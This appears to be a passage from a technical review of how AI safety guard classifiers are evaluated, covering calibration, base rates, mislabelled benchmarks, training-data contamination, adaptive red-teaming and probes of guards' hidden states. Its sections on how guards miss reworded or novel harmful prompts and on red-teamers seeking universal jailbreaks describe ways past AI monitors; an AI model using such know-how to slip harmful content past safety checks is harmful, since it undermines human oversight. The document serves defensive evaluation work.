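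To correct this, Górski and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides each logit by a constant before turning it into a probability. They fitted the constants and the thresholds on some of the 520 prompts, of which 505 concern crime. The best settings for crime were a constant of 4.3 and a threshold of 0.025. A typical safe text had a logit of about −3.3, which becomes −0.77 after division and gives a probability of 0.32, far above the threshold. The classifier therefore flagged every safe text as crime. Refitting on data that included safe text lowered the false positive rate to 5.5%, but it also lowered the average F1 on the harmful prompts from 0.700 to 0.496.

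Even perfect calibration on a balanced benchmark doesn't carry over to real traffic. A score of 0.9 there means odds of 9 to 1 that the text is harmful. If only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, those odds have to be divided by 999, which leaves a probability of about 0.9%. (This assumes that the harmful and harmless texts are otherwise like those in the benchmark.)

### What the common test sets measure

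Moderation sets, such as OpenAI's, contain texts labelled under a written content policy. Aegis 2.0 is similar but covers a wider range of harms. A classifier that follows a different policy from the test set's will lose points wherever the two policies disagree.

ToxicChat is closer to ordinary use because its prompts come from people who used a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna. Human annotators labelled the prompts for toxicity and jailbreaking, and marked about 7% as toxic. With so few toxic prompts, it is a better test of false alarms than most benchmarks, although harm is still far more common in it than in the traffic imagined above.

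HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests, so they measure only recall. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. WildGuard's test set mixes ordinary and adversarial prompts, some synthetic and some written by people.

A useful check on any F1 score is what a guard would get by flagging everything. Its recall would be 1 and its precision would be h, the share of prompts that are harmful, so its F1 would be 2h / (1 + h):

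| Test set | Share harmful | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | about 7% | 0.13 |
| PolyGuard-PL | 43.7% | 0.61 |
| XSTest | 44.4% | 0.62 |
| HarmBench | 100% | 1.00 |

By this standard, the scores of Bielik Guard (0.475) and Baszta (0.562) on PolyGuard-PL are worse than useless. Górski and colleagues calculated that labelling all 520 harmful Polish prompts as crime would give an F1 of 0.910 when all the categories are pooled. The tuned Bielik Guard scored just below that, at 0.903, and Baszta just above it, at 0.929.

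Flagging more prompts as unsafe can raise a classifier's average score over several test sets, even if it lowers the score on some of them. Zaratiana and colleagues tested GLiGuard with and without a rule that marks a prompt as unsafe if it falls into any harm category. The rule raised F1 from 93.4 to 97.7 on SimpleSafetyTests and from 95.8 to 99.0 on HarmBench. Both sets contain only unsafe prompts, so false alarms are impossible. On OpenAI's moderation set, the rule lowered F1 from 73.0 to 69.0. The average over five sets rose from 87.0 to 87.7, so the team adopted the rule. The final scores are slightly optimistic because the team reported them on the same sets it used to choose the rule.

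### Current scores, and who produced them

*HaloGuard 1.0* has one of the widest recent comparisons of open guards. The guard's own developer, Astroware AI, published these F1 scores for prompts in July 2026:

| Guard | OpenAI moderation | ToxicChat | HarmBench | WildGuard | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard, 4 billion parameters | 87.4 | 84.5 | 99.2 | 96.2 | 92.1 |
| HaloGuard, 0.8 billion | 83.7 | 83.5 | 98.7 | 95.9 | 90.9 |
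| PolyGuard-Qwen, 7 billion | 74.1 | 71.5 | 98.7 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 68.8 | 68.9 | 100.0 | 88.9 | 86.2 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 72.1 | 70.8 | 98.9 | 88.9 | 85.8 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 73.5 | 51.3 | 97.2 | 73.0 | 75.9 |
| ShieldGemma, 27 billion | 80.5 | 72.9 | 57.3 | 54.3 | 70.0 |

The abstract gives the larger HaloGuard an average of 92.0, presumably a rounding difference. The error rates are less consistent. The report gives the larger model's false positive rate as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another. It gives the smaller model's rate on English prompts as 4.3%, but the English row of a table in its multilingual evaluation lists 22.1%, and the accompanying text describes the two figures as the same. The report doesn't mention using a different set of prompts for that row.

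The scores for the rival guards also warrant caution. Where the comparison overlaps with the one by Zaratiana and colleagues, the scores are identical, and the Qwen3Guard scores also match those Qwen published in 2025. These are probably the same results reused across papers, so the matches don't confirm that the scores are correct.

The published HaloGuard comparison also shows Qwen3Guard only in its strict setting. The loose setting would cut the smaller HaloGuard's lead on ToxicChat from 14.6 points to 0.7. Qwen's average of 90.0, which uses the better setting for each dataset, is less than a point behind the smaller HaloGuard's. Choosing the setting this way inflates Qwen3Guard's average, but the published gap probably overstates HaloGuard's lead.

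Another developer's test shows that guards with similar average F1 scores can have different false-alarm rates. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) presents a guard with 4 billion parameters that scores within one F1 point of the strongest open guard but, by the developer's own figures, flags fewer than half as many harmless prompts.

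Outside testers have fewer reasons to favour one guard, but they still make choices that affect the result. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tests guards on ToxicChat, XSTest and WildGuard's test set. Artificial Analysis calls the analysis independent, though it ran the test in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards. Some guards need a policy from the user, so the testers wrote one. ShieldGemma's was a single guideline that covers more than the four categories the guard was built for, so a low score could reflect the guideline as well as the guard.

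The wording around a prompt can also affect a classifier's accuracy. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, gave five guard models the same prompts in seven templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by one percentage point across the templates, while that of the smallest ShieldGemma model ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%.

### Wrong labels

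Benchmarks contain mistakes, so a guard can lose points for a correct answer. The HaloGuard team reviewed 1,420 of its guard's apparent errors on English prompts and judged that 731 (51.5%) were mistakes in the benchmark, 648 were real errors and 41 were ambiguous.

Nearly all the supposed label mistakes were harmless prompts that the benchmark had marked as harmful. The team judged that 77% of the guard's apparent misses were prompts of this kind, such as "Tell me a joke about men", while only 3% of its apparent false alarms were actually harmful. With the corrected labels, the smaller model's F1 rose from 0.909 to 0.953, and the share of harmful prompts it missed fell from 9.5% to 3.1%.

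*HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't name the reviewers or report how many there were, whether they knew the guard's verdict, or how often they agreed. They judged each prompt by HaloGuard's constitution, which had also shaped its training data. Someone applying a stricter policy might reasonably call the joke harmful, and the label would then reflect a difference in policy, not a mistake. The team didn't rescore the other guards with the corrected labels, so 0.953 isn't comparable with their scores.

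Reviewing only the errors also biases the result. Suppose a benchmark has 500 prompts labelled "harmful" and 500 labelled "harmless", and that 40 of the "harmful" ones are really harmless. The guard passes 30 of those 40 and flags the other ten:

| | Original labels | After correcting only the apparent errors | After correcting every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 450 of 500 (90.0%) | 450 of 470 (95.7%) | 440 of 460 (95.7%) |
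| False positive rate | 20 of 500 (4.0%) | 20 of 530 (3.8%) | 30 of 540 (5.6%) |

Nobody checked the ten flagged prompts because they looked like correct detections, but a full review would have shown that they were false alarms. The partial correction therefore makes the false positive rate look better than the original labels suggested, when it is actually worse. The HaloGuard team calls its corrected figures conservative because it reviewed only some of the errors, but that reason doesn't account for this bias.

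The drop in the false positive rate after correction, from 4.3% to 3.2%, is also odd. The report attributes it almost entirely to relabelled prompts joining the harmless group, but by its own rates, fewer than 7% of the "harmful" prompts could have changed groups. This could explain the drop only if the benchmark had more than four times as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, or if the team averaged the rates in a way the report doesn't explain.

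An independent review would use people with no stake in the guard, hide the guard's verdicts from them, and include a random sample of the cases it seemed to get right. The correction to F1 might well be smaller. The relabelling in *Paved with True Intents* raised F1 by 1.1 points, compared with 4.4 here, although the classifiers and prompts were different.

### Test items in the training data

A classifier trained on its test set may score well only because it has memorized the answers. Górski and colleagues searched Baszta's training data for texts from six public Polish benchmarks. They found 899 of the 900 texts in one benchmark, PL-Guard, and 765 of the 900 in its adversarial version.

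The team collected Polish safety data from many places to train Baszta, and included PL-Guard's test files as ordinary training sources. PL-Guard has careful human labels and 200 safe texts, which made it look like an ideal benchmark but also made it attractive as training data. Baszta scored an F1 of 0.997 on it for detecting unsafe text, with a false positive rate of 1.0%, but the team excluded the result because of this overlap. Two of the other benchmarks overlapped only partly with the training data, so the team removed the 610 overlapping texts and tested on the rest.

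The search ignored capitalization and spacing but otherwise required an exact match, so it would have missed a paraphrase, a translation or a text with one word changed. It also covered only Baszta's own data, because the team couldn't inspect the data used to train rival guards. An outsider has the same problem with any guard whose training data aren't public.

Training on one part of a dataset and testing on another gives a classifier a milder form of familiarity with the test data, and SIREN also had this advantage. HaloGuard may have had it too, even if no test item leaked. Its training sources include 49,550 records from WildGuard and smaller numbers from both Aegis sets and ToxicChat, which are four of the seven datasets in its average score.

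Of the other three sets, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests are close to saturated. That leaves OpenAI's moderation set, where the smaller HaloGuard is 2.7 points ahead of the best rival in the table's source, a guard from NVIDIA, and the larger HaloGuard is 6.4 points ahead.

*HaloGuard 1.0* also calls PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual test, "genuinely out-of-distribution" because the test's English source is WildGuard's data, which the paper says was not a source for HaloGuard's multilingual data. The list of training sources makes that claim hard to accept.

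### New prompts

To test how well guards handle unfamiliar prompts, Young compared ten of them on 1,300 public prompts and 145 he wrote for the study. He made most of the new prompts less obviously harmful than the public ones. Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones.

These accuracies can't be compared directly. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones, so a guard that rarely flags anything will seem to get much worse on the new set. (The paper's counts for each source add up to 1,545 prompts, but its error analysis and its scores fit 935 harmful and 510 harmless.) From the published totals one can work out roughly how many harmful prompts each guard caught in the two groups:

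| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5 billion | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The ranges cover every possible result on the ten new harmless prompts, from none correct to all ten. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard caught a far smaller share of the new harmful prompts than of the others. Llama Guard 3 did about equally badly on both groups of harmful prompts, so its accuracy fell almost entirely because the mix of harmful and harmless prompts changed. The same is true of the much smaller fall for IBM's Granite Guardian, which Young singles out for generalising best. Its detection rate is similar for both groups, but it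 misses about half the harmful prompts in each.

The large drops could mean that the guards had trained on the public prompts, but Young cautions that the study can't prove this. The new prompts were also harder by design, and he chose styles he expected to work. A fairer test of memorisation would compare public prompts with new ones of the same style and difficulty. With only 145 new prompts, each score also has a margin of error of about 8 points.

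The study found that two of the guards answered the prompt instead of classifying it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their outputs. This failure won't show up in ordinary error rates if testers drop outputs that lack a clear verdict.

### What adaptive red-teaming adds

In red-teaming, people or programs try to get harmful content past a system. A fixed test set can include old attacks, but its prompts don't change when the classifier blocks them, whereas a real attacker can see that an attempt failed and try something else.

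Recall is a poor guide to how long someone who keeps trying would need to get past a guard. If each new attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the guard has 99% recall, but the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. Real attempts aren't independent. A person may succeed sooner by learning from failures, or may never succeed if they keep repeating a bad idea.

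Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used red-teaming to look for universal jailbreaks, which are single approaches that work on a wide range of prohibited questions. These are harder to find than a prompt that works on one question, and more worrying because anyone who learns the approach can reuse it. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking an early version of the system, and none found an approach that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's for most of the target questions.

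Adversarial testing measures things a test set leaves out, such as how much effort an attack takes, whether it works on other questions, and how useful the resulting answer is. But failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the success rate could still be 1% per attempt. The result also depends on the testers' skill, their incentives and what they know about the system. It applies only to the version they attacked, and should be reported with that version's false positive rate, because a classifier can resist every attack by blocking everything.

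*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a continuous red-teaming programme but leaves results over successive versions to future work. For now, its evidence on attacks comes mainly from fixed prompts.

### A minimum evaluation

The tester should first fix the policy, the guard's version, the input template and the threshold. The threshold should come from a separate labelled sample with plenty of safe text, or the tester may repeat Baszta's experience with the threshold of 0.025.

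The test needs at least three kinds of data. A random sample of the operator's own traffic gives a realistic false positive rate. Harmful prompts written after the guard's release, each with a harmless counterpart, measure recall on material the guard can't have memorised. A public benchmark allows comparison with other guards, if someone has searched the training data for the benchmark's examples and, where possible, near-duplicates of them.

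Randomly sampling traffic is a poor way to measure recall. In the earlier example, the guard leaves roughly 956,000 prompts unflagged, 100 of them harmful, so a reviewer who reads 10,000 of these prompts would expect to find about one that is harmful. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold helps, as long as the tester weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

At least two people should label each text under the same policy the classifier receives, without seeing the classifier's output. They should report how often they disagreed and recheck some of the texts the classifier appeared to label correctly, as well as its errors.

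The results should include recall at false positive rates of 0.1% and 1%, precision at several plausible base rates, and calibration. Each should have a margin of error and be broken down by language and type of harm. Comparing a score with those of two simple baselines, flagging everything and counting words, shows whether it is impressive. Outputs with no verdict should count as errors.

It also helps to measure recall separately on the requests that the protected chat model would answer. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karne, which found that guards and internal monitors flag refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Suppose a chat model refuses 800 of 1,000 harmful requests, and a guard catches 95% of those but only half of the other 200. The guard's overall recall is 86%, but it misses 100 of the 200 harmful requests that the chat model would answer. If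 the system faces motivated attackers, the evaluation should also include red-teaming and report the hours spent and the number of attempts.

Finally, the tester should record why each miss happened. This requires access to the guard's scores and hidden states, and a probe with the controls described earlier. The probe gets its own threshold, chosen to give the same false positive rate as the guard:

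| What the tester finds about a missed prompt | What to record |
|---|---|
| The label is wrong, or the text alone can't settle it | Neither kind of failure |
| A threshold chosen for this kind of prompt would catch it without exceeding the allowed false positive rate | Action failure: misplaced threshold |
| The verdict score is too low for that, but the probe flags it | Action failure: the verdict doesn't use the information |
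| The probe doesn't flag it either | Possible representation failure: try other layers, tokens and kinds of probe, with more labels |

A single entry in this table is weak evidence, because a probe with a 5% false positive rate would flag about three of 60 misses even if it had learned nothing. If it flags 20, most are probably action failures.

A probe's results also depend on which token it reads. In 15 chat models, Mishra and colleagues confirmed the difference that Zhao and colleagues had found between the end of the request and the last token before the reply. But monitors that read the end of the request performed poorly on reworded prompts, and a simple word-based classifier ranked harm better than the original Latent Guard at that position in every model. For a guard, these results suggest placing the probe at the end of the text under review, rather than immediately before the verdict,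 and running a word-based classifier on the same misses. If that classifier flags the same 20 prompts, the guard's verdict still failed to reflect useful information, but the probe has provided no evidence that the guard represents harm beyond the words themselves.
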